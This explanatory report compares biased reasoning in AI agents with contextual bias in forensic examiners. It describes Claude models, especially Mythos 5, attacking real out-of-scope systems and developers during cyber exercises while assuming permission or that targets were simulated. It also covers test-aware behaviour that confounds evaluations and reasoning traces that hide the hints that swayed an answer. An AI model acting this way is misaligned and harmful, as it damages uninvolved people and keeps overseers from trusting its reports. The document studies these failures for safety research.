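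Reminders about the limits of the task worked, but their effect faded quickly. The researchers inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this message was the last thing Mythos 5 had read, it stopped in 90% of replays. The rate fell to 55% after the model had taken one more turn, 45% after two and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the model carries on mainly because it has already started, and saw the same pattern in the internal research model and Opus 4.7. These replays began partway through an attack, so the models might stop more readily in a fresh run.

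Letting the internal research model end its task also helped. The model had started searching the internet because it couldn't find its original target, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. In the replays, the researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. It then gave up within four turns of finding its target gone in all of the earlier-starting replays. When the replay started later, while the model was debating whether its internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time.

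The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort it. The command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it looked elsewhere and broke into the outside machine.

A model that can't report failure is under pressure to find an assumption that lets it continue. Niimi's request for ten journal articles, which didn't let the models answer "I don't know", may have created similar pressure. Giving a model a way to report failure isn't a complete fix. Anthropic tested this only on the internal research model, which usually carried on once its reasoning had turned to whether its internet was real.

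### Assuming permission

Evidence that the target was real had no effect on Opus 4.7 because it had already identified the target as real. When Anthropic asked it at various points in the attack whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time and was otherwise unsure. It also answered 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When the researchers asked it to weigh the possibilities, it gave a 47% chance that the company had an arrangement with the organisers and a 25% chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

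Claude should have checked, given a one-in-four chance of attacking an uninvolved company. But questions about who owned the system or whether Claude had permission appeared in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers asked who had given it permission, its answer was always that no one had.

The researchers then added different kinds of evidence to the transcript and replayed it. The table shows how often Opus 4.7 still accessed the real company's site. More intrusive actions include changing data, trying to get past a login and scanning for weaknesses.

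| Added to the transcript | Any access | More intrusive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice from the site prohibiting access | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

A correction therefore has to address the particular assumption behind the action. If a hospital's AI system skips a check because it assumes a radiologist will read its report, it has made the same kind of mistake as Opus 4.7, and showing it that the patient is real wouldn't help.

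### A separate incident in the UK

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real developer's software project and described the people it was targeting as "personas". AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a false statement that it had no access presumably did not contribute to the model's actions.

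AISI's researchers then tested how much evidence would stop the attack (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Like the models in Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 worked from summaries of its earlier steps. These summaries used words such as "persona" and "sim", so its assumption had become part of its input. The researchers replaced those words with neutral ones, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

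After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, including those with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section reading "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This result depended partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

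The study also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the developer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant. But human developers use these assistants too, so the file is about as likely to appear in a real project as in a simulated one. The last ratio in Bayes' rule is then close to 1, and the file shouldn't change anyone's mind, whatever they believed beforehand. The 90% figure is better evidence of bad reasoning than the 79% figure because the prompt doesn't justify treating the file as a sign of simulation.

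In 34% of the model's answers, the reasoning was that the exercise must have a reliable solution and that the developer must therefore be part of it. This reasoning is circular because it assumes that attacking the developer was the intended solution.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 faulty arguments of this kind. All 15 favoured the view that the developer was simulated, which the researchers take as a sign of motivated reasoning. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developer was real and people are less likely to notice a bad argument for a true conclusion. The comparison between models is more convincing. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

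### Signs of doubt inside Mythos 5

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5's internal activations didn't match its words. It used a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's activations into a short written description. The trace referred to the environment as simulated at 234 actions. In 44 of these cases (19%), the description suggested that something was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did.

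Another tool measures how closely the activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word. In sentences that stated without hedging that the environment was simulated, it detected activations associated with words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

Anthropic says these results only weakly suggest that Mythos 5 secretly knew the truth and are inconclusive on their own. The autoencoder's output can include fabrications. The 19% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the autoencoder would suggest that something was real in a simulated environment.

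The researchers also applied the autoencoder to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless. For 4% of them, the autoencoder's output consistently suggested that the model was rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the answers argued that it was safe to continue, so the output may just have been a description of the text.

### Newer models and the effect of training

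Newer Claude models do better in tests based on the incidents. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, where the only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also used a model to grade biased reasoning from 1 to 10 (worst) in 12 scenarios designed to provoke it. Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

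Mythos 5 averaged about 4 on this scale, slightly better than most older models, which averaged 4.5 to 5.9. Yet in the simulated exercises it took severely harmful actions at least twice as often as any older model. Biased reasoning therefore probably explains only part of this behavior, and a greater willingness to take risks may explain much of the rest.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Some of this improvement may come from the newer Claude models recognising that they were in a test, since they were much more likely to suspect that the scenario was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real situations.

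This problem is growing. Anthropic's audits look inside the model for signs that it thinks it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that such signs were linked to a specific choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those for Opus 5.

The training evidence is easier to interpret. Anthropic took a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 and gave it a wider range of exercises in respecting limits, including impossible tasks in which the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure. The copy's average biased-reasoning score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released version of Mythos 5, trained from the same starting point without these exercises, scored about 4.1. This comparison is close to the experiment still missing for mirages, in which two copies of a model would learn from different rewards.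 However, it used only 12 scenarios and doesn't show which exercises helped.

Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with a few early exercises of this kind but released a version without them. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic is now fairly confident that leaving them out was a mistake.

The source of the bias is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. If so, biased reasoning should become more common as training goes on. But when Anthropic checked five models, mild forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, and the rate stayed flat or fell.

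Anthropic also suggests that models may learn to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because many of their training tasks are simulated. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying, correctly, that the website or app it was using was simulated. Models that describe a typical X-ray when none is attached may similarly be falling back on what was usually true in training.

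The wording of the prompt may also matter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises test designers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A model can use a false claim about its environment to explain away what it encounters, whereas an instruction still applies even if the environment isn't what the designers intended. The reminder that stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays was an instruction of this kind, although its effect had more than halved three turns later.

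## What experiments on forensic examiners found

Forensic examiners can also reinterpret ambiguous evidence to fit what they have come to believe. The FBI's mistaken identification of Brandon Mayfield in 2004 is an unusually well-documented example, because records show how the examiner interpreted the crime-scene print before and after he saw Mayfield's.

### How the FBI misread the Madrid print

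The FBI searched for the Madrid print in databases holding the known prints of more than 47 million people. In such a search, an examiner marks the points where ridges end or split, and a computer lists the 10 or 20 known prints that fit those points best. The examiner then compares the listed prints with the unknown print by eye. Mayfield's print was on the list, and as many as 10 of its points agreed with the Madrid print in position, direction and the number of ridges between them. In *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General called this degree of similarity extraordinarily rare. The similarity misled three FBI examiners and a fourth expert whom the court had appointed.

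The similarity then changed how the first examiner read the Madrid print. He had marked seven points for the search before he saw Mayfield's prints. During the comparison he changed his reading of five of them, for example from a split to an ending, which made them closer to Mayfield's print. Spanish police later matched the Madrid print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Daoud's known prints showed that the examiner had read four of the five points correctly the first time.

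The examiner also added five matching points that have no counterpart in Daoud's prints, which took his total from 10 to 15. The Inspector General's office called this circular reasoning. The examiner told investigators that he normally ignored his search markings when he compared prints, so he never had to explain why his first reading was wrong.

When the examiners made the identification, they didn't know that Mayfield is a Muslim or that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. They had learned both facts by the time the Spanish police reported in April that the prints didn't match. The FBI laboratory declared itself "absolutely confident" before finding out why the Spanish police disagreed. The Inspector General's office blamed this mainly on the similarity of the prints and overconfidence, but thought that what the examiners had learned about Mayfield probably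 contributed.

Withholding Mayfield's background would therefore not have prevented the original error. His fingerprint misled the examiners, and they needed it for the comparison. Most experiments on contextual bias test the effect of background information, so they bear more directly on the FBI's failure to reconsider than on its first mistake.

### Examiners who met their own old cases

The first experiment on working fingerprint examiners used the Mayfield case as its context. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, planned it with David Charlton, who ran a British police fingerprint laboratory. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, Charlton was so sure that examiners wouldn't change their opinions that he urged Dror not to waste his time.

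*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) describes a test of five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point in the following 12 months but didn't know when. A colleague gave each of them a pair of prints and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. Each pair actually came from a real case, and the same examiner had judged it a match in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

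The examiners were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One again called the pair a match, three now called it a definite non-match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

Five people is a very small sample, and no group judged the prints a second time without the story. But examiners' ordinary inconsistency is unlikely to explain the result. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. At that rate, at least four of five examiners would change their conclusions by chance in about one in 2,000 experiments. Examiners may be less consistent after five years, but even if they changed 30% of their judgments, this would happen only about 3% of the time.

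Dror and colleagues similarly point out that if they had tested 50 examiners and none of the additional 45 had changed their minds, nearly one in ten would still have been susceptible. This reasonably supports the claim that the effect exists, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in normal work, because the story effectively gave the examiners the answer. Someone who hears from a trusted colleague that a pair of prints is a famous false match has some reason to doubt that it matches.

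A follow-up experiment used more routine information. In *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), Dror and Charlton gave six examiners eight pairs each from their own past cases, 48 judgments in all. Half the pairs came with no background, and the rest came with information suggesting that the examiner's earlier judgment was wrong. For example, an examiner who had excluded a suspect might be told that the suspect had confessed, and one who had found a match might be told that the suspect was in custody at the time of the crime. Two experienced examiners outside the study had confirmed the earlier judgments.

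| Earlier judgment | Background supplied | Judgments changed |
|---|---|---|
| Match | None | 1 of 12 |
| Match | Suggested a non-match | 4 of 12 |
| Non-match | None | 1 of 12 |
| Non-match | Suggested a match | 0 of 12 |

This experiment is the source of the often-quoted figure, repeated by Stewart and Kukucka, that examiners changed 17% of their own judgments (four of 24) after hearing of a confession or an alibi. Without any background information, the examiners changed two of 24, or 8%. If the background information had no effect, chance alone would put at least four of the six changes among the judgments made with it about one time in three. One examiner made three of the six changes.

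The table also gives less reason to worry about confessions than the usual summary does. All four changes that followed background information were away from a match, so information that pointed towards guilt never changed a judgment to a match. The only examiner who switched from a non-match to a match had received no background for that pair. The experiment provides no evidence that confessions have an effect, though 12 judgments are too few to rule one out.

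### DNA, computers and autopsies

DNA evidence involves more judgment than its reputation suggests when a sample mixes material from several people. *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) used a mixture from a real gang rape case. One attacker had named other men in return for a lighter sentence, and state law required evidence to back up his testimony. The analysts in the case, who knew this, concluded that one of the named men could not be excluded as a contributor.

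The researchers gave the same data to 17 DNA examiners from one accredited laboratory but didn't tell them about the plea deal. Twelve excluded the man, four found the data inconclusive and one agreed with the original analysts.

This is strong evidence that DNA examiners disagree about difficult mixtures, since all 17 had the same data and worked under the same guidelines. Dror and Hampikian cite further support from work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which laboratories used identical data to calculate how rare a matching profile would be. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 435,000 to about 1 in a quadrillion.

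The evidence that the plea deal caused the original conclusion is much weaker. The researchers did not randomly assign examiners to hear about the deal, and the original analysts may have differed from the 17 in training or how they approached mixtures. The researchers also chose the case, and a case with a surprising conclusion is more likely to attract attention. They acknowledge that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework.

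A larger experiment with assigned groups tested examiners of digital evidence. In *A Hierarchy of Expert Performance (HEP) Applied to Digital Forensics* (2021), Nina Sunde and Dror gave 53 examiners from eight countries the same hard drive, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study reveals worrying biases of forensics experts*. The scenario was a leak of confidential information. One group received only the scenario, and each of the others also received information that pointed strongly to guilt, weakly to guilt, or to innocence.

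The researchers compared the examiners' findings using 11 traces on the drive. None of the traces was complex, but no examiner found them all. Two thirds found between five and eight, and about a quarter found four or fewer, according to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*. Examiners who had reason to think the suspect was innocent found the fewest, and those who had heard only that she had a motive found the most.

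The group with the strongest signs of guilt did not come first, as it should have if examiners found more whenever guilt seemed more likely. Perhaps a confession makes a thorough search seem unnecessary, whereas a motive gives an examiner something to look for. But an even split would put only about 13 people in each group, so the order may be partly luck. The researchers also found that examiners were inconsistent with one another and, according to The Justice Gap, described this as an urgent reason for quality assurance. The experiment suggests something the fingerprint studies couldn't show, which is that context may affect what an examiner finds as well as how the examiner interprets it.

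The most disputed experiment concerns deaths of young children. In *Cognitive Bias in Forensic Pathology Decisions*, Dror, Melinek and colleagues (2021) gave 133 forensic pathologists one of two versions of a hypothetical case with identical medical findings. The child was Black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend in the first version, and White and in the care of a grandmother in the second. Pathologists were more likely to rule the death a homicide in the first version. The researchers also reported that ten years of Nevada death certificates recorded homicide rather than accident more often for Black children than for White children.

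Many medical examiners objected strongly. Race and caregiver changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The critics also argued that the caregiver's identity is legitimate information, because pathologists are supposed to consider the circumstances when they rule on how someone died. The researchers hold that neither fact is medical, so neither should alter the ruling. The death certificates can't settle this, because they would show the same pattern if the true rates of homicide differed.

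Much of the disagreement is about what the pathologist's job is. Who was looking after the child doesn't change what accidental or inflicted injuries look like, so it is task-irrelevant for a pathologist who only interprets injuries. But it does change how likely homicide was before the injuries are considered, so it is relevant to ruling on whether the death was a homicide. The experiment is good evidence that non-medical information affects these rulings, but whether the effect counts as bias depends on what the ruling is meant to express.

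### What the 29 studies add up to

In *Cognitive Bias Research in Forensic Science* (2019), Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, reviewed 29 studies in 14 disciplines. That total includes every study in the review, whether or not it found bias. Later papers sometimes cite all 29 as demonstrating bias, and Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) quote a line to that effect in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*.

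Cooper and Meterko judged two of the studies too flawed to be useful evidence. Eleven of the 29 were about fingerprints, and the other 13 disciplines had one to three studies each. Only 22 reported separate results for practitioners or trainees, or for practitioners combined with students. The rest used university students or the general public.

The review's main conclusion rests on practitioners and trainees, and divides their studies by the source of the possible bias:

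| Possible source of bias | Studies that found an influence |
|---|---|
| Information about the suspect or the crime | 9 of 11 |
| How examiners received the comparison sample | 4 of 4 |
| Knowledge of an earlier decision | 4 of 4 |

One study tested whether the clothes found with a skeleton affected anthropologists' judgment of its sex, according to a guest post by Innocence Project researchers for CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics. In another type of study, participants compared a crime-scene hair with hair from a single suspect or with a line-up of hairs from several people. *Justice at Risk* describes an experiment in which crime scene investigators interpreted a scene differently depending on whether they had heard that it was a suicide or a violent death.

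Similar results from such different tasks make it unlikely that contextual bias is limited to fingerprint examination or to one research group's experiments. But a count of positive studies doesn't measure the size of the effect, and it gives a small study the same weight as a large one. It can also make the evidence look more consistent than it is, because experiments that find no effect are often harder to publish.

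### Experiments that found no change in conclusions

Some experiments with practitioners found no significant effect of context on the final decision. Hall and Player (2008), in *Will the Introduction of an Emotional Context Affect Fingerprint Analysis and Decision-Making?*, gave 70 fingerprint experts the same unclear mark. One group read that it came from a forgery case and the other that it came from a murder case. Many in the murder group said the information had affected their analysis, but the two groups' conclusions didn't differ significantly.

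Kerstholt and colleagues found no effect of suggestive background information on Dutch shoe print examiners in *Shoe Print Examinations* (2007), or on firearms examiners in *Does Suggestive Information Cause a Confirmation Bias in Bullet Comparisons?* (2010). Each experiment had at most about a dozen examiners.

One response is that these examiners knew they were in an experiment. Dror and Hampikian argue that invented context doesn't have the same effect as context an examiner believes is real, which is why Dror and colleagues tested people covertly. This is plausible, but it can also be used to dismiss any negative result, and the experiment on pathologists did find an effect with an invented case.

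A better explanation for Hall and Player's result is that the context they gave examiners didn't point to an answer. A murder may raise the stakes, but unlike a confession, it doesn't suggest that a particular suspect left the mark. Their experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the seriousness of a crime has little effect on experts' conclusions, but it doesn't show what effect a confession would have.

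The studies of shoe prints and bullets did use suggestive information, but they were too small to rule out an effect. If context really does raise the share of changed judgments from 8% to 17%, as in Dror and Charlton's experiment, researchers would need roughly 240 judgments with context and 240 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference, assuming the judgments were independent. Dror and Charlton had 24 of each. Experiments of this size will often miss a real effect, and they tend to exaggerate the effects they do find.

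### Whether biased examiners are wrong more often

Curley, Munro and colleagues give the fullest critique in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*. They accept that context can influence examiners, but think the research is too weak to support firm recommendations. They point to small samples, missing control groups and statistical tests whose requirements the data didn't meet. They also cite Cooper and Meterko, who observed that none of the studies explained how it randomised participants. Studies also differed in how much participants knew about the experiment's purpose, so some participants may have done what they thought the researchers expected.

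According to the critique, the experiments also may not represent real work well. Examiners judging images on a screen may lack the tools and scales that a laboratory provides. Dror and colleagues' covert test is a partial exception because the examiners used their normal equipment and had unlimited time.

Several of these criticisms apply only to some of the experiments. The covert test had no control group, but Dror and Charlton's follow-up did. Many studies didn't measure accuracy, but independent experts had checked the prints used in these two, so an examiner who changed their mind was very probably wrong. The complaint about sample size is harder to answer. Dror and colleagues explain that they could use only examiners who had never seen Mayfield's print and whose old case files they could obtain secretly. This explains why the sample was small, but it doesn't make the results more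 informative.

Another argument in the critique is that bias and error differ. In *CSI*, an article published by The Open University, Curley and Munro point out that a suspect's prints are more likely than not to match those from the scene. If so, information that biases an examiner towards a match will often favour the correct conclusion.

Suppose that 100 suspects have confessed and that 90 of them really left the print. An examiner who ignores the confessions and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the suspect left the print, will judge 80 cases correctly and wrongly match two innocent suspects. Now suppose the confessions make her more willing to declare a match, so that she correctly matches 85 of the 90 but also wrongly matches five of the other ten. She is now right in 90 cases instead of 80, but she wrongly matches five innocent suspects instead of two.

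Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the harm. The additional mistakes affect people who confessed falsely, whom independent fingerprint evidence would have helped most. Curley and Munro themselves accept that the practice may be legally and ethically inappropriate even if it makes examiners more accurate, because jurors may in effect count the confession twice.

They also warn that too little context can cause errors. In one rape and homicide case, detectives told a laboratory to look only for semen, and the examiners missed blood that later proved important. This is a good argument for telling examiners what questions the case raises, but it doesn't show that they need to know who has confessed.

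In 2025, Curley and new colleagues ran an experiment that addresses some of the earlier criticisms. They recruited 195 members of the public online and showed each of them 36 short videos of a man walking down a corridor. After each video, participants saw a photograph of either the same man or a similar-looking one. Before seeing some of the photographs, they read that a "super-recogniser", someone with exceptional ability to recognise faces, had judged the photograph a match or a non-match. For the rest, they read that no super-recogniser had seen the material. The experiment had a control condition, random assignment of the videos to conditions and a known right answer.

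The table shows the average number of correct answers out of six, as estimated by Curley and colleagues.

| Super-recogniser's supposed opinion | Photo shows the same man | Photo shows a different man |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 5.01 | 4.53 |
| None | 4.94 | 4.72 |
| Non-match | 4.53 | 5.00 |

True statements tended to raise accuracy and false ones to lower it, although only two of the differences from the control condition were statistically significant. A false "non-match" lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points when the photograph showed the same man, and a true "non-match" raised it by about 5 points when the photograph showed someone else. A false "match" lowered accuracy by about 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

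Overall, the statements made no significant difference to accuracy, but the design almost guaranteed this. Each kind of statement was true exactly half the time, so it carried no information, and the gains from true statements roughly cancelled the losses from false ones. A real expert's opinion would usually be right, so following it would probably raise average accuracy. The result supports Curley's argument that bias needn't mean more errors, but it also shows that false information leads people to wrong answers. The participants weren't examiners, so the figures shouldn't be applied to forensic laboratories.

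In an experiment also from 2025, Stewart and Kukucka examined a different situation, in which software searches for a face and a person reviews the candidates. They found that bias affected both how people perceived the faces and what they decided.

### Ambiguous evidence, strong context and expertise

Context should matter most when the evidence is close to the line between two conclusions. Let $x$ be how strongly two prints appear to agree, and suppose that an examiner declares a match when $x$ is greater than a threshold $t$. If a confession lowers the threshold by an amount $b$, it changes the conclusion only when

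$$t - b < x \le t$$

A clear match lies well above this range and a clear non-match well below it, so the confession doesn't change the judgment in either case. A stronger context makes $b$ larger and puts more cases within the range. This would help explain why four of five examiners changed their minds when they believed they were looking at the prints from the FBI's famous mistake, but only four of 24 judgments changed in response to routine details.

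In several experiments, the judgments affected by context were mostly about difficult evidence. In Dror and Charlton's study, five of the six changed judgments were of pairs of prints that independent experts had rated as difficult. Dror and colleagues describe earlier work in which emotional stories and images made university students more likely to judge that unclear prints matched, but had minimal effect when the prints clearly matched or clearly didn't. The DNA mixture in Dror and Hampikian's study was also difficult, and they stress that their result doesn't extend to clear profiles from one person.

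The 2025 face experiment is an exception. Low-quality videos did not make participants more susceptible to the super-recogniser's opinion, at least as measured by accuracy. But the poor videos reduced accuracy only from about 82% to 78%, so they may not have been ambiguous enough to test whether ambiguity increases susceptibility.

In the Mayfield case, the examiner accepted weaker agreement than usual, but he also changed his reading of the print, which made $x$ itself larger. The threshold model leaves out this second effect. It is harder to detect than a lowered threshold, because the final chart shows 15 matching points and looks like strong evidence. Evidence that looks clear in a finished report may therefore have been ambiguous when the examiner first saw it.

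Experience reduces the influence of biasing information but doesn't eliminate it. In an experiment published in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* in 2009, fingerprint specialists and untrained people received biasing information while checking another person's conclusion. It influenced both groups, but the untrained people more. The specialists mostly became more reluctant to reach a definite conclusion. This bias can let a guilty person go free, but it is less likely to produce a false match.

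Natural ability may help less than training. In the face experiment, participants' scores on a standard test of face recognition didn't predict their accuracy or how much the super-recogniser's opinion affected them. But only one of the 195 participants scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser, so the experiment can't show how such people would respond. Experience may even have made matters worse in the Mayfield case, where the laboratory's confidence in its examiners led it to discount the Spanish result.

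### How well each claim is established

Contextual bias among forensic examiners is well established. No single experiment is enough to show it, because the covert test was tiny, the follow-up's result could be due to chance, and the DNA study wasn't randomised. But the studies have different weaknesses, and the review's positive results come from many kinds of evidence and several research groups. The Mayfield records also document a change in how a working examiner read a print in a real case, which experiments rarely do. The null results are too few and too small to outweigh this evidence.

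The size of the effect is poorly established. Estimates from practitioners range from no detectable change to changes by four examiners out of five, and much of that range reflects how strongly the context pointed to an answer. The 17% figure is especially misleading as a general estimate, because half of it would be expected without any context. There is also little good evidence on how often information suggesting guilt turns a correct non-match into a false match, which is the question that matters most to an innocent suspect. The two early fingerprint experiments found changes only in the opposite direction when examiners received biasing information.

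The effects of bias on casework are the least certain. Contextual information is common in real cases. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) reports that more than 40% of formal requests for forensic examination mention the suspect's criminal record. Bias contributed to at least one serious error, in the Mayfield case, but nobody knows how many wrong conclusions it causes, because conclusions in criminal cases can rarely be checked against the truth. In 2002, the head of an FBI fingerprint unit testified that the bureau had made a mistaken identification about once every 11 years. The Inspector General's office didn't try to confirm that figure, which could only have included mistakes that someone had noticed. The Mayfield error was discovered because another country's police had the same print and found the man who left it.

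## How irrelevant information sways models, and whether they report it

Irrelevant information can also sway a language model, and the model's trace often doesn't show it. The influence is easier to test in models than in forensic examiners, because researchers can give a model the same case twice with one detail changed.

Lee, Kang and Shin (2026), in *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?*, took neutral versions of murder mysteries and added a person's gender, race or relationships. The added details influenced every model they tested, and models commonly labeled a detail irrelevant even though it had shifted their conclusions. Sometimes the conclusion stayed correct but the reasoning behind it changed. Relationships, especially hostile ones, did much more damage than race or gender. The largest model was the most stable, though several small models did better than much larger ones.

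Lee and colleagues think developers have concentrated on biases about identity and neglected biases about relationships. But a hostile relationship can be relevant. If a suspect hated the victim, that is a motive, and a model asked to identify the murderer may be right to take it into account. It is harder to defend a model that uses the detail after labeling it irrelevant.

Religion in loan applications is a cleaner test, since it has no obvious bearing on whether someone will repay. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 judge 2,500 applications in two versions that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, it treated the applicant's debt as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.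 Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion as a reason.

That figure probably understates how open the model was, because models vary from run to run and some decisions would have changed anyway. The experiment shows that religion affected some decisions, but it can't identify which ones. Suppose the decision changed in 10% of pairs, with 6.85% favouring the minority applicant and 3.15% going the other way. The difference is 3.7 points, but about six in ten of the changes could be due to chance, and a trace that didn't attribute those to religion would be accurate.

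Casual remarks can have much larger effects. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) gave seven models everyday choices, such as which flight to book. They then repeated each question with a passing remark that counted against the model's first choice, for example that people had criticised the airline's labour practices. Each model switched between 31% and 53% of its choices. Some of these switches may be reasonable, since a user who brings up labour practices may care about them. But ratings of medical urgency also shifted significantly after remarks that clearly shouldn't matter, such as a patient mentioning that Mercury was in retrograde.

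### Do models have the same biases as people?

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases known from psychology. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios, and collected more than 2.8 million answers to variations on them. One bias was anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards the first number they see. A question might mention that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year, and then ask how many people live in Florida. The true figure is over 20 million, so an answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as biased.

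On average, between 17.8% and 57.3% of answers fitted the bias being tested. Larger models tended to show less bias. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases, except the tendency to blame people's behaviour on their character rather than their circumstances, which they made worse.

These percentages don't measure how often irrelevant information changed an answer, because the researchers didn't compare each answer with the one the model would have given without the misleading detail. They only scored each answer as biased or not, so a model that chose at random between two options would look biased half the time. Some of the "biased" answers are also defensible. In one of the paper's examples, an electrician and a therapist are dressed differently, one in overalls and the other in a dress shirt. The researchers count it as bias to guess that the therapist is the one in the shirt,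 even though clothes are evidence about someone's job.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, made the missing comparison for six biases and seven models. Each of 30 management scenarios had a version with the biasing detail and a version without it, and the models answered each version ten times by choosing a point on a scale. Let $\mu_T$ be the average answer with the detail, $\mu_C$ the average without it and $n$ the number of points on the scale. The bias score is

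$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

where $k$ is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score means the detail moved the model in the direction it usually moves people. A score of 0.1 is a shift of a tenth of the scale.

Only anchoring was positive. Four of the other five biases leaned the opposite way in all seven models, but with five scenarios for each bias, only the reversal for framing (whether a choice is described in terms of gains or losses) was statistically reliable. The shifts were large, averaging 24% to 30% of the scale, ignoring direction, in three of the four model families. So models can be very sensitive to irrelevant details without being biased in the way people are. AI pipeline designers can't assume that a remark that pushes a fingerprint examiner towards a match would push a model the same way.

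More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias, but the models reasoned less than the experiment allowed. GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 tokens of reasoning however high Kraishan set the limit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. The result may not hold for models that reason at length.

### How often the trace mentions a hint

The best-known test of whether models disclose what swayed them is an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025. It has three steps:

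1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint in the prompt, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. Where the model used the hint, check whether its trace mentions it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For hints claiming that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being brief.

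Anthropic then trained Claude on hard maths and coding problems, hoping a model that relied more on its reasoning would also be more open about it. Disclosure rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

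Newer figures are higher. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave similar hints to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found disclosure rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its result in Anthropic's experiment. The higher score doesn't show that R1 became more honest, because Young's hints were more explicit, the standard for disclosure was looser, and the company serving R1 may have updated it.

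Young's results show that the standard makes a big difference. For the first column of figures below, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint. The second column comes from a keyword search, and a panel of three other models judged only the cases where the search found nothing.

| Hint | Disclosed, according to the judge | Disclosed, according to keywords and panel |
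|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
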